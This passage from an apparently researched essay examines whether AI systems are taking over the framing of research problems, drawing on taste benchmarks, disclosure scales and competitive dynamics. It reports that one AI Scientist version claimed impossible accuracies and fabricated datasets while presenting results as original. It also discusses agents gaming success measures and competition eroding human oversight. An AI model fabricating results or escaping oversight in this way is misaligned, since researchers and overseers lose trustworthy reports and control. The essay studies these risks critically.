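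Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for original ideas by having an AI model sort 540 of the submissions by whether they followed a known recipe, combined known parts, changed a part or invented one. The model found no inventions, but the human experts' submissions contained none either. The result may reflect the kind of task more than a limit of the AI systems, because someone with 40 hours of computing to raise a score has little reason to invent anything.

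### Picking the better idea

An agent that writes 15 research questions also has to choose one. Tests of how well agents choose have given conflicting results, partly because they use different standards for what makes an idea good.

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, used citations. They define a paper's potential impact as the number of citations it can expect over all future years,

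I(p) = E[c₁(p)] + E[c₂(p)] + E[c₃(p)] + …,

where c₁(p) is the number of new citations that paper p gets in its first year, c₂(p) the number in its second, and so on. Nobody can observe this sum, so in practice they used citation counts to date. From 2.1 million papers they built about 720,000 pairs, matching two papers from the same field and year, one of which had many more citations. They trained models to read the two titles and abstracts and pick the more cited paper.

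The best model, Scientific Judge, chose correctly in 82.7% of 1,000 test pairs. A model had to give the right answer with the papers in both orders, so guessing would succeed only a quarter of the time. GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 81.6% without Scientific Judge's special training, a difference too small to matter much. More strikingly, models trained on older papers also did well on papers from 2025, and a version trained only on computer science improved in mathematics and physics too.

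Tong and colleagues used a version of this judge to train a second model, Scientific Thinker, which reads a paper and proposes a follow-up. During training, the model wrote several ideas for each paper, the judge compared every pair, and each idea earned a reward equal to the share of comparisons it won. Three other AI models preferred the larger Thinker's ideas to those of the same model before training 81.5% of the time. But nobody carried out any of the ideas, and Si's experience shows that judgments made before ideas are carried out may not hold afterward.

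Scientific Judge gives some support to Herbert Simon's view that framing needs no special faculty, since a fairly small model learned part of a community's taste from examples. But the model learned to predict which papers other researchers will cite, and researchers cite papers for many reasons besides the quality of their questions. When Tong and colleagues matched some test pairs by author, institution and topic, the training still helped, though they accept that this doesn't remove every bias.

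Models seem to do much worse when the differences are smaller and nobody knows the outcome yet. *TASTE: Can AI Models Judge AI Safety Research Proposals?* (Hasan Baig, Hailey Joren and Joe Benton, Anthropic's Alignment Science blog, August 2026) compared models' judgments of proposals with experts' preferences. According to Kanke, the models reproduced those preferences little better than chance.

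In Kanke's own experiment, each AI agent ranked its five proposed experiments before any were run and estimated the probability that each would pass a threshold the agent had set. Three AI auditors later chose the most valuable of the five. The agent's first choice matched theirs in 38% of cases, while a random pick would have matched in 20%.

This is weak evidence of skill at choosing experiments, because taking the first one on each agent's list did about as well. The agents' own choices did better by 3 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −8 to 15. Agents tended to write the obvious experiments first and then rank them in roughly that order.

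The probability estimates were more accurate than a simple base rate. But a fresh copy of the same model, which saw only the paper and the five short descriptions, predicted the results about as accurately as the agent that had searched the literature and designed the experiments. Every label in the study came from an AI model. The agents also knew that all five experiments would run, so they had less reason to rank carefully than a scientist with money for only one.

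The study also shows that a proposal's success can depend on where it sets the threshold. Four of the agents' proposals tested whether a language model's own prediction errors do more harm than random errors of the same size. All three AI reviewers thought that all four results supported the idea. But only three of the proposals passed, because they had set the threshold at a difference of 5 percentage points, while the fourth had set it at 8.

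Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, tested how well LLMs choose what to do next after a research project has produced results. They gave eight models the goal and main results of each of 19 machine learning papers. The models had to choose between a next step that the paper's own authors had recommended and a plausible one from a similar paper. The test used 80 such pairs, and each model saw every pair in both orders.

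The models chose the authors' option in both orders for 45.0% to 67.5% of the pairs, compared with 25% for guessing. They chose the other option in both orders for 15.0% to 36.2%, and changed their answer with the order for the rest. Ten people also tried some of the pairs, but saw each in only one order. They chose the authors' option in 61% of the cases where they made a choice, so human researchers don't agree closely with the authors either.

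An AI model can have a sensible reason to disagree with a paper's authors about what to work on next. One paper described an assistant that sends scientific tasks to the right specialised agent 90% of the time, and its authors wanted to connect it more closely with scientific computers. Claude Opus 4.5 chose to make long tasks more reliable first, because a ten-step task would go right only 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35% of the time. When Trehan and Chopra asked it to predict what the paper's authors would choose, it switched to the authors' option. It seems the model chose differently at first even though it could roughly predict their preference.

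Trehan and Chopra therefore don't call the authors' choice correct. In 24 of the 80 pairs, at least four of the eight models consistently chose the option the authors had not. If many laboratories left this decision to such models, their projects might drift in the same direction, even if each choice was reasonable.

### Seeing that a whole field has the wrong problem

None of these tests measures whether an AI can recognise that a whole field has framed its problem badly, as Lavoisier did when he made chemists account for air. Wolf found that current models lack this ability. If people are better at it, it may be the part of framing they have most reason to keep rather than hand to AI.

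Agreement with human choices is a poor measure of how well AI systems choose research questions, because a system that agreed perfectly with its field would make all the field's mistakes. If a version of IdeaTaste had existed for chemistry in the early 1770s, when most chemists still explained burning by phlogiston, a proposal to look for phlogiston in another metal would have matched far more of the next year's work than a proposal to weigh the air around a reaction.

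Citation counts have the same fault. Tong and colleagues' definition adds up citations over all future years, so a paper neglected at first could still score well. But they trained their model on citations to date, and they acknowledge that some papers become influential only much later. Training a system to propose the kind of work the community already rewards could make it less likely to question the community's assumptions.

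Zhong and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. Their human reviewers also read AI proposals that resembled no 2026 paper, in case these were good ideas that people had missed. On average, the AI proposals with a human counterpart trailed human papers by 15 points on expected success, and those without one trailed by 26. This is fair evidence that most departures from what people do are worse, but weaker evidence about the rare exceptions, because the reviewers read only 48 proposals without a counterpart. The reviewers had also learned what a promising idea looks like from the field they were judging, as Lavoisier's contemporaries had.

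A test can avoid this problem by scoring results instead of agreement. TasteVal gives a model full credit if its method works, even if the model ignores what everyone usually does. But this works only because the scoring measure stays fixed throughout, and reframing a problem often changes what a good measure would be, as it did for Maxwell.

Some evidence suggests that machines lack certain human blind spots. As a doctoral student in 2014, Krenn wrote a program called Melvin, which designed a quantum experiment that he and his fellow students had failed to find in months of trying. His adviser, Anton Zeilinger, noticed that the design was asymmetric although the quantum state they wanted was symmetric, and suspected that the state's symmetry had biased them. Quanta Magazine also reports that two microbiologists at Imperial College London, José Penadés and Tiago Dias da Costa, gave Google's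 Co-Scientist a question they had already answered but not published. It offered some poor ideas but also their own hypothesis, which had taken them far longer to reach. Costa thought they had been stuck in one way of thinking.

In both cases, people asked the question and the machine found an answer they had overlooked. Penadés said he didn't know whether a machine could ask a very good question. Krenn finds it very difficult to see how such programs could produce a change like Einstein's theory of gravity, but he is optimistic, partly because nobody fully understands how people make such changes.

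A better test would use a framing that a field has since abandoned. Hassabis's idea of a machine that knows only the physics of 1910 is one example. Researchers could judge its answers by later evidence, whatever physicists thought in 1910. Such a test would be hard to do well because the people preparing it would know the answer, as STAHLp's makers did, and could reveal it through the material they included. They would also have to count false alarms, because a system that called every field mistaken would be right about gravity in 1910 but wrong about most other things. If the test used a field's current framing, nobody could grade the answers for years.

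## Who frames the problems in AI-assisted research today?

Tests of research taste measure how well AI systems choose a question when asked, but in practice researchers often don't ask them to. Many researchers now publish some account of how they used AI, and readers can work out from it who framed the problem.

Tian and Narayanan (2026), in *From Formulation to Articulation*, propose a scale for doing so. Both work on information theory, the mathematics of communication and data compression. They think a claim like "the AI proved the theorem" hides too much, and they want authors to report who formulated a problem separately from how they solved it. Their scale has three levels:

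- **F-0, human-formulated:** a person gives the AI system a target, such as a conjecture to prove, that is specific enough for the system only to look for a solution.
- **F-1, AI-refined:** a person supplies a field, a broad objective or a first question. The system then proposes a smaller problem, a conjecture or a reformulation that materially changes the direction of the research.
- **F-2, AI-originated:** a person gives only broad guidance about the field. The system finds the question and explains why it is new and important before anyone selects it for study.

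To claim F-1, researchers have to show that the system's proposal changed what they did. F-2 requires much more evidence. It isn't enough for the system to restate a person's problem, produce a close variant of it, or justify it afterwards. Researchers therefore need a record of their whole exchange with the system, including the first prompt, because a hint along the way could have given it the question.

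The scale mostly covers one of the six framing decisions, the choice of the specific question, so an F-0 project may still leave some of the others to AI. In one of Tian's projects, on storing data across several computers, GPT-6 Astra proposed an argument that reduced the problem to a more manageable form. Tian and Narayanan rate the project F-0 because Tian set the problem.

### Mathematics: old questions, new answers

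Tian and Narayanan applied the scale to 24 recent results that researchers had obtained with AI, and rated every one F-0. Several concern the Courtade–Kumar conjecture. Suppose a string of random bits X passes through a noisy channel that flips each bit with probability p, and comes out as Y. Someone may keep a single bit f(X), computed from the original string in any way they like. The conjecture limits how much that bit can reveal about Y:

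I(f(X); Y) ≤ 1 − h(p),

where I is the information that the two share, in bits, and h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the uncertainty that the noise adds to one bit. Keeping one of the original bits reaches this limit, so no cleverer summary can beat it. Thomas Courtade and Gowtham Kumar proposed the conjecture more than a decade ago, and in 2026 several teams announced proofs that they had found with AI.

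One of these teams, Hessam Mahdavifar and Ahmad Beirami, divided the work much as the division-of-labour view recommends. They report that AI systems produced the proof of the conjecture under their general direction. They also asked what happens when someone may keep several bits instead of one, and chose which constructions to try and which computations to run for that question. They found that with eight or more bits and a very noisy channel, keeping original bits is no longer the best choice. They found no exception for two to seven bits, which led them to a new conjecture.

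The 24 results are a small sample from one field, and Tian and Narayanan had to rely on what authors disclosed. They worry that some authors may not want to disclose that their question came from an AI.

OpenAI's October 2026 release is much larger, with 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 families of related results. They include claimed solutions to famous problems, such as the Unique Games Conjecture in theoretical computer science. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day later because of a sign error, and about 42% of the main results have a version that a computer can check, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026).

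People at OpenAI posed the model about 4,000 problems as part of an evaluation (The Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*), then published the results they judged significant enough (International Business Times, *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*). In *New Math from OpenAI*, the blogger thezvi (2026) quotes part of the standard prompt, which asked the model for an answer rather than a better question, even when the problem was open: "the intention is that you should resolve it and present a full solution".

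OpenAI says nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that the mathematician Andrew Sutherland would treat this claim as unverified until other people can use the model. If the claim is true, people finished their part of the framing before the solving began, and the model decided how to split each problem into parts. But the solver was a frontier model, not the narrow system that the safety argument calls for.

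There is no good evidence that any of the 4,000 problems originated with AI. Tian and Narayanan rate two of the manuscripts, including one on Courtade–Kumar, as F-0, and the same rating follows for any other conjecture that mathematicians had already published. In its announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI didn't say who compiled the list. If its staff had a model collect open problems from the literature, humans would still have posed the problems, but the staff would have left part of the choice of area to the model.

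Some of the families also contain consequences of the main result, and if the model identified an important one, it might have posed a new question. To establish F-1, mathematicians would need to see how the model arrived at those consequences, but OpenAI has published summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten families.

The exercise was meant to test a model, which bothered many mathematicians. In September, 28 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed an open letter about AI companies using open problems as benchmarks. They warned that this practice could shut down lines of inquiry without producing new techniques, questions or understanding, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026). More than 8,000 colleagues have also signed. A mathematician often chooses a problem for what she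 will learn by working on it, whereas someone testing a model only needs a problem that is hard and unsolved.

AI companies sometimes give their models less specific instructions. When Anthropic had its Claude Mythos Preview model look for weaknesses in cryptography, it asked for "genuinely hard findings" rather than easy ones, according to Willison (2026). Such an instruction lets the model choose which weakness to pursue. The work might count as F-1, depending on whether people had already picked the systems to attack and what to look for in them.

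### Biomedicine: the next experiment

Biologists leave more of the framing to AI. In May 2026, *Nature* published studies of Google's Co-Scientist and FutureHouse's Robin, two systems that propose what to test. *When AI Starts Suggesting What Scientists Should Test Next* (Thakur, 2026) describes both.

Co-Scientist, the system that Anna Pertl used to look for ways to attack MYC, uses several agents built on Google's Gemini model to generate ideas, criticise and compare them, and refine the better ones. A supervising agent coordinates the work. Researchers set the objective and decide which proposals to test. In one application, they asked it for existing drugs and other compounds that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer. They tested some of its candidates on four lines of leukaemia cells, with non-cancerous cells for comparison. One compound, KIRA6, worked best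 on the KG-1a line and less well on two of the others.

This work is hard to place on a scale made for theorems, because a hypothesis in biology is usually both an answer to one question and the start of another. The work is F-0 if the question was which compounds slow the leukaemia, since KIRA6 is then a possible answer, and F-1 if the question was whether KIRA6 slows it, since the system posed that question. F-0 fits better because the researchers had already settled the disease and the kind of treatment they wanted, and the candidates didn't change that direction. People also chose the measure when they picked the cells and the test.

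Robin is a clearer case of AI-refined work. Researchers at FutureHouse, a nonprofit laboratory in San Francisco, built it to connect literature searches with the analysis of experimental data. They used it on dry age-related macular degeneration, a disease that can damage central vision, and the work went roughly as follows:

1. Robin proposed a line of attack, which was to make the cells that support the retina better at taking up and breaking down debris.
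2. Researchers ran the first experiments and asked Robin what to do next.
3. Robin recommended measuring which genes were active in cells treated with Y-27632, a compound that blocks enzymes involved in this clearing process.
4. The measurements revealed higher activity in *ABCA1*, a gene for a protein that helps move fats out of cells.
5. Robin identified two further drug candidates, ripasudil and KL001. Researchers later found the same rise in *ABCA1* in cells treated with ripasudil.

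People chose the aim by naming the disease. Robin chose the approach, suggested specific questions and used the results to decide what to ask next. Researchers ran the experiments and could have refused any suggestion, but they let Robin's proposals shape the project. This meets the definition of F-1 but not F-2, because a named disease and the goal of treating it are already a fairly definite objective. The result is preliminary, since the rise in *ABCA1* is only a clue to how the treatment might work.

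### Machine learning and physics: loose and tight briefs

Some machine-learning researchers hand over nearly everything to AI after choosing the area. The Japanese company Sakana AI built The AI Scientist to produce a complete paper, including the idea, experiments and text. When Sakana put the system's papers through peer review, people chose the subfield and which papers to submit. The system came up with the specific questions, designed the experiments and decided what to try next. That makes the work at least F-1. It would count as F-2 only if Sakana showed that the subfield was just broad guidance and that the system had justified each question before anyone selected it. Fujimura's five runs come closer to F-2, because he set a much broader area.

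Choosing which papers to submit affects how good the system's framing looks, even though it isn't a framing decision. If a system writes many papers and people submit the best few, an acceptance is partly evidence of those people's taste.

The AI Scientist may also have changed problems without permission. Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, and his colleagues tested version 2 and another system, Agent Laboratory. Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* reports that version 2 sometimes claimed 95% or 100% accuracy on a task where the team had made this impossible by adding noise to the data. Both systems had apparently made up datasets at times and then reported results as if they had used the original one. This replaced the problem with a different one, but someone reading only the final paper would have thought that people had chosen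 the data. Shah's study had not been peer-reviewed when Undark described it.

Reed, Daly and colleagues at the University of Maryland use a much tighter arrangement in *Principles and Techniques for Agentic Research in Experimental Physics* (2026). Their framework, PhysKit, is a collection of written procedures and programs for general AI agents. Before a long run, the researcher and the agent agree on the project's goals and limits. PhysKit then freezes the main measures of success so that the agent can't raise its score by altering them. The agent proposes a solution, scores it, reviews the result and plans another attempt, often for many rounds.

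In one of Reed and colleagues' six case studies, an agent looked for a model of how a defect in boron nitride behaves under light, and found one that explained the data better than published models. People had chosen the aim, area, question and measure of success, so the work is F-0. But the agent chose the representation, and Reed and colleagues also expect agents to formulate hypotheses and interpret results. All six cases come from their own research group, and they haven't yet measured how much the framework helps.

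Freezing the measure guards against cheating, but it also makes reframing harder. If an agent in Maxwell's position found that its model of magnetism also described electric currents, it would keep improving its score on magnetism until someone stopped the run and agreed to a new goal.

### Research inside AI companies

AI companies use their own systems more heavily than almost anyone else. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern". Its *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People therefore give the intern its problems by definition. OpenAI also states that its staff choose the research priorities and which ideas and results to follow up, and make decisions about scaling, pausing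 and deploying its systems.

OpenAI's figures suggest that people often keep steering after they have set the task. People intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. OpenAI doesn't separate the kinds of intervention, so correcting a file name and telling the agent that it is measuring the wrong thing would both count, although only the second reframes the problem.

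OpenAI also sorted the text its agents produce by type of work, and found that high-level planning was a minimal fraction of it. This is limited evidence of human control, because an agent could change what a laboratory studies with one sentence of advice, while a program it writes may run to thousands of lines.

OpenAI wants to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The company says the system would advance deep learning and alignment under human supervision, but no longer describes it as limited to well-defined tasks. Such a researcher would presumably choose at least some of its own questions.

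Anthropic measures something slightly different. In September it published an index of how much of its AI research and development its Claude models carry out, using a scale from the research group Epoch AI. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the scale runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with full autonomy. The upper levels are:

- **AL3, "collaborates":** AI can do large parts of a task under close human direction.
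- **AL4, "leads":** AI can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.
- **AL5, full autonomy:** AI can identify a problem, work out what to do about it, develop and test a solution, and deploy it, all without a person.

Claude "led" 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% had reached at least the level of collaboration, and none had reached AL5.

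A system can "lead" without choosing the question, because a person writes the high-level prompt and the system identifies the problem only at AL5. But if a researcher asks Claude to find out why a training run became unstable, she has chosen only the aim and the general question. Claude may still decide what to measure, which smaller questions to ask and when to give up on an explanation. The 26% therefore probably includes both F-0 and F-1 work, which the index can't separate. The index also wouldn't show when a researcher takes a question from Claude and types it back as a prompt.

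Both companies report on themselves. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) points out that OpenAI set and defined its own goal, took the measurements and graded the result. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026), Anthropic calculated its figures from internal records, including Slack messages, and acknowledges that the field has no standard method and that using AI to rate AI's work is risky. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company plans to let outside evaluators monitor such figures from inside the company.

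In an earlier comparison that bears more directly on framing, Anthropic assessed whether a model or a human researcher had picked the better next step in a research session. The model's choice was better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, according to a summary by gentic.news. Anthropic still considered people better at choosing which problems matter and at recognising a dead end. The result fits TasteVal, where models did well at choosing experiments for a problem that people had set.

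### Which decisions have moved

Tian and Narayanan rated only results in information theory. Extending their definitions to the other cases gives the following picture.

| Case | Framing decisions people made | Framing decisions AI made or shared | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 722 manuscripts | Aim, question, measure of success, and apparently area | Split into parts | F-0 |
| Co-Scientist on leukaemia | Aim, area, general question, measure of success | Specific compounds to ask about | F-0, arguably F-1 |
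| Robin on eye disease | Aim | Line of attack, specific questions, when to revise | F-1 |
| Sakana's AI Scientist | Aim, area | Question, measure of success, split into parts, when to revise | At least F-1 |
| PhysKit on boron nitride | Aim, area, question, measure of success | Representation, split into parts | F-0 |
| Work that Claude "leads" | Aim, area, general question | Split into parts, and probably some specific questions | F-0 or F-1 |

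People choose the aim in every case and the area in nearly every case. The task that has shifted most to AI systems is splitting the work into parts, which they now do routinely, even in projects that count as human-formulated. AI systems have begun to choose the specific question where people can test many suggestions with few resources, as in machine learning, or where they already have laboratories ready to try the next idea, as in biomedicine. They do this least in mathematics, perhaps because mathematicians have left so many precise questions that AI companies haven't needed new ones.

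It is less clear whether people or AI decide when to revise a problem. Robin used experimental results to pick its next question, and Anthropic's models seem to be good at choosing a next step. But OpenAI's researchers still intervene in most of the longer tasks, and the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested revised their questions badly. People seem to have handed many of the small revisions to AI but kept the decision to abandon a project.

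Published accounts probably understate how much of the framing has passed to AI. Few papers would mention the kind of conversation that Liao and colleagues studied, in which a scientist asks ChatGPT what to investigate. A mathematician could take a topic from a chatbot, turn it into a precise conjecture and give the conjecture to an agent to prove. Unless she described the first conversation, a reader would rate the result F-0.

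## Does competition push laboratories to hand framing to AI?

The safety argument's last premise is that people will keep framing the problems. A laboratory could hand framing to AI because people are slow, even if nobody has decided that machines frame problems better. Once AI can solve a problem in an afternoon, the week a scientist spends choosing the next one takes up most of the project's time.

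### The cost of waiting for a person

The following calculation is only an illustration, and its numbers don't come from a real laboratory. Suppose people spend a share f of a project on framing, and AI does the rest s times faster than people did. The whole project then speeds up by

1 / (f + (1 − f)/s).

Amdahl's law, from computer engineering, gives the overall speedup when only part of a job gets faster. If human framing takes a fifth of a project's time and AI does the rest ten times faster, the project takes 0.2 + 0.8/10 = 0.28 of its old time, so the laboratory works about 3.6 times faster. If AI did the framing ten times faster too, the laboratory would work ten times faster.

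The AI-framed projects may be worse, of course. Let v be the value of an average AI-framed project as a fraction of the value of a human-framed one. Handover pays when 10 × v is more than 3.6, so the AI-framed projects need to be worth only about 36% as much. In general, the threshold is

v > 1 / (1 − f + fs).

At s = 100 it falls to about 5%, because waiting for the human framer now takes up 96% of the project.

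So handing framing to AI can become worthwhile even if AI gets no better at framing, as long as it gets faster at solving. In Mario Krenn's study, scientists found about a quarter of the AI's research ideas interesting. If one AI-framed project in four were as good as a human-framed one and the rest were worthless, v would be 25%. A laboratory that handed over framing would then lose value at s = 10 and gain a great deal at s = 100.

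Many projects also include time that AI can't shorten, such as waiting for cells to grow or following patients after treatment. If this fixed time is a share g of the original project, handover pays when

v > (g + (1 − g)/s) / (g + f + (1 − g − f)/s).

| Share spent framing | Fixed laboratory time | Speed of AI at the rest | AI-framed projects must be worth at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | none | 10 times | 36% |
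| 20% | none | 100 times | 5% |
| 10% | 60% | 10 times | 88% |
| 10% | 60% | 100 times | 86% |

Because 60% of the project is fixed, even an infinitely fast AI would lower the threshold only to 0.6/0.7, or about 86%. Such a laboratory has little reason to accept poor questions just to save time.

The pressure should therefore be strongest where people can test answers quickly. In machine learning, as Agrawal and colleagues point out, researchers can test a design by running the code, sometimes thousands of times a day. In mathematics, they can test a proof with a proof checker. Testing takes longer in materials science, where chemists have to make the substance and measure it, and in medicine, where earlier work has to wait for clinical trials. Robots could change this by speeding up laboratory work. If they did the fixed laboratory work in the table's third row six times faster, the threshold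 would drop from 88% to about 61%.

Mathematicians have handed over less framing than biologists, although by this reasoning they should be among the first to hand it over. Perhaps f is close to zero for them, because someone who already has a list of precise questions saves no time by asking AI for new ones. The pressure to hand over framing would grow as AI worked through the list. The biologists who used Robin may have wanted suggestions they hadn't thought of, a benefit not included in the calculation.

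The calculation also assumes that the scientist and AI never work at the same time. If she framed her next project while AI solved the last one, she could work up to five times faster with f = 0.2, which would raise the threshold at s = 10 from 36% to 50%. At s = 100 the threshold would stay at 5%, because AI would still be idle most of the time while she framed. If she also used AI to help her frame, and that halved her framing time, the threshold at s = 10 would be 56% even without the overlap, so partial help makes a full handover less attractive.

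Other omissions make the pressure look weaker than it is. Framing and solving often alternate, as they did for Maxwell, and every return to the human framer adds another wait. The calculation also leaves out salaries. Most importantly, v is only the value to the laboratory. If handing over the framing made a dangerous system more likely, people outside the laboratory would suffer most of the harm, and that harm wouldn't affect the laboratory's decision.

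### Why tools tend to become agents

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern uses Amdahl's law to argue that companies will remove people from decision-making. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading program's decisions, no improvement to the program can make the whole process more than twice as fast. A firm that keeps the overseer is then at a crippling disadvantage against rivals that have none. It may replace the person with an AI that is worse in many respects, as long as the AI is much faster or cheaper. Gwern adds that people want results rather than advice, just as drivers want directions only so that they can arrive. The online resources for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* likewise say that AI companies build agents because users want them.

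Gwern also argues that agents learn better than tools, because an agent can choose what to learn from. Suppose a drug becomes toxic at some dose between 0 and 1,000 milligrams, and a researcher wants to find that dose to within about a milligram. Testing doses at random would take roughly a thousand tests, but if she uses each result to choose the next dose, always testing the middle of the remaining range, she needs only about ten, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Similarly, AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves in recorded human games, but it became superhuman by playing against itself and exploring positions that weren't in those records. Since an agent can always choose not to act, Gwern concludes that the best agent will be at least as capable as the best tool.

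This is a strong argument for letting a solver choose its own experiments, but the researcher who tests doses keeps the same question and measure of success throughout. Gwern therefore gives laboratories a reason to let AI split problems into parts and make small revisions, which they are already doing, but much less reason to let it choose the aim or the area. Language models also gained most of their knowledge by predicting fixed collections of text before developers turned them into agents, so a system can learn a great deal without choosing its own data. Gwern accepts that laws and fear of disaster may slow the adoption of agents, and links to a report in which Drexler argues that narrow tools will win economically anyway.

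Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, describes how a company might come to hand AI more than the execution of tasks. At first, people check the AI's work carefully. After months without a mistake, they stop checking in order to save time, and then they start giving it vaguer tasks. If an AI has written successful advertisements for a year from detailed instructions, its managers may realise they can just ask for a new campaign based on what has worked before. Similarly, after a laboratory's AI solver had answered a hundred precise questions well, the staff might just ask it to find something promising, leaving it to choose the specific question and perhaps the research area.

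Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thinks competition would spread such habits even if nobody planned it. Natural selection works wherever three conditions hold: individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. Hendrycks applies this to AI systems, but it could apply to laboratories too, since they have different working methods, copy one another, and gain money and staff at different rates. The Price equation, which Hendrycks uses to justify the conditions, has a simple form when variants copy themselves exactly:

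Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄.

Here z is some trait, w is how much each variant multiplies in one round, and bars mark averages. Cov is the covariance, which is positive when variants with more of the trait multiply more.

Let z be 1 for a laboratory that hands over framing and 0 for one that doesn't. Suppose half of all laboratories hand it over and grow by 20% a round, while the others don't grow. The covariance of w and z is 0.05 and the average growth factor w is 1.1, so the share of research done in laboratories that hand over framing rises from 50% to about 54.5% in one round. Even if no laboratory switches from one group to the other, the share reaches about 86% after ten rounds.

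Real laboratories don't compete this directly. Universities rarely close a laboratory because a rival publishes faster, and a grant panel can decide to reward something other than output. Developers also influence selection among AI systems. According to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), the most salient selection pressure on today's strongest systems is gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model step by step to improve its score on a training objective. Developers choose that objective. Hendrycks says unprecedented global coordination could stop the competition that natural selection depends on. He also argues that selection will favour selfish AI systems, but AI could take over framing from people even if it were perfectly obedient.

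The change might also be hard to reverse. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that firms with strict human oversight will lose to firms that give AI more control. They add that people take years to train, whereas a company can copy an AI for the cost of the computing. Employers must also follow labour laws and pay social security contributions for people but not for AI. And once people expect AI to take over a task, they have less reason to learn it, which makes the takeover more likely.

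Kulveit and colleagues concentrate on the economy, culture and government, and mention research only as another area where similar arguments would apply. They argue that institutions have served people's interests partly because they couldn't function without people's work. This also applies to research, where scientists have had some say over what to study because nobody else could do the work. If research no longer needed them, they would lose that influence even if no law or funding rule changed. The loss might be hard to notice, because discoveries could become more common while people chose fewer of the questions.

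The philosopher Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this account includes only feedback that strengthens the trend. When people see a technology threatening something they value, they organise against it, and their opponents organise too. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's metaphor that technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it. Some mathematicians are already resisting, as the open letter from 28 Fields medallists shows. Governments can also intervene despite competition. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 because of officials' findings.

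Jedlička gives reason to doubt that the handover is inevitable, but he doesn't show that resistance would be strong enough to prevent it. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that gain from replacing people to spend some of the proceeds on influencing politics and public opinion, which would weaken that resistance. The government interventions that Fortune reports concerned access to finished models, so a company could comply with them while letting AI choose questions in its own laboratories.

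### What keeps human framers valuable

Competition can also make laboratories value human framers more. A scientist with an excellent question may now lack the resources to answer it, but if AI makes solving easy enough, she can answer it at once. Agrawal and colleagues use a formula that multiplies the four stages of research together, so better design tools increase the value of better questions. They expect AI to concentrate human work on generating ideas in some fields, such as the social sciences, and to bring high pay to the few people with the judgment for it.

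They also cite some evidence that AI can increase demand for people. A 2024 study by Cavalli found that specialist laboratories hired more biologists after AlphaFold appeared. However, the new staff checked and interpreted its predictions, so the study shows that tools that solve problems can create human work, but not that this work is framing.

Another of their examples is closer to framing. The economists Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan knew that a defendant's appearance strongly predicts whether a judge will detain them before trial, but not which features matter. They had an algorithm alter mug shots to make release more likely, then asked people to name the difference between each original and its altered version. People noticed that the altered faces looked better groomed and fuller, which turned the algorithm's pattern into something researchers could ask about. Someone looking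 through thousands of ordinary mug shots would probably have missed the fullness. But a current AI model that can describe images might also be able to name the difference, so people may not be needed for this step much longer.

Agrawal and colleagues also discuss economist Chad Jones's work on "weak links", the slow tasks that limit a whole process. Jones calculates that automating all cognitive work, which accounts for about a third of the economy, would raise output by only 50% even if machines did it infinitely fast. The speed-up formula gives the same result, since the other two thirds would take as long as before and 1/(2/3) = 1.5. If people kept doing the framing, it could become the weak link of research, and good framers would be very valuable.

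But when framing is a valuable bottleneck, companies also have a reason to hand it to AI. The higher a good framer's salary, the more a company could save by automating her work. Cheap solving therefore protects human framers only while AI is clearly worse at framing. Agrawal and colleagues assume that human judgment will remain hard to match, but their assumption covers only about ten years.

Accountability also protects people's role in framing, regardless of how well they frame. In 2023, the journal *Nature* announced that it would not accept a language model as an author, because an author has to answer for the work. In 2025, the US National Institutes of Health, the world's largest public funder of medical research, announced that it would not treat applications substantially developed by AI as an applicant's original ideas. That rule comes close to regulating who frames, but it is hard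 to enforce because a scientist can rewrite a machine's question in her own words. Authorship rules are weaker, since a person can take responsibility for a paper whose question came from AI.

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi thought that responsibility improved scientists' questions. Agrawal and colleagues quote his view that hunches are weighty decisions because scientists risk their time, money and reputation on them. An AI system has no career to lose, but a laboratory that acts on its suggestions still takes these risks, so it has a reason to check the suggestions carefully, at least when each one is expensive to test.

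Bad questions do the most harm where experiments are scarce. Suppose a hospital can run only two trials a year. Proposing trials faster then has no value, and handing framing to AI helps only if the AI-framed trials are better than the human-framed ones, so the threshold is 100%. The same applies to a fully booked telescope. Agrawal and colleagues describe a case from materials science in which scientists at Meta and Georgia Tech used 40 million simulations to look for porous materials that could capture carbon dioxide from the air. Critics said the candidates would have trouble binding the gas, and one wished the team had "computed a bit less and thought a bit more". A.J. Medford, a member of the team, replied that they had wanted to try out better techniques and find new challenges, not to identify new materials conclusively.

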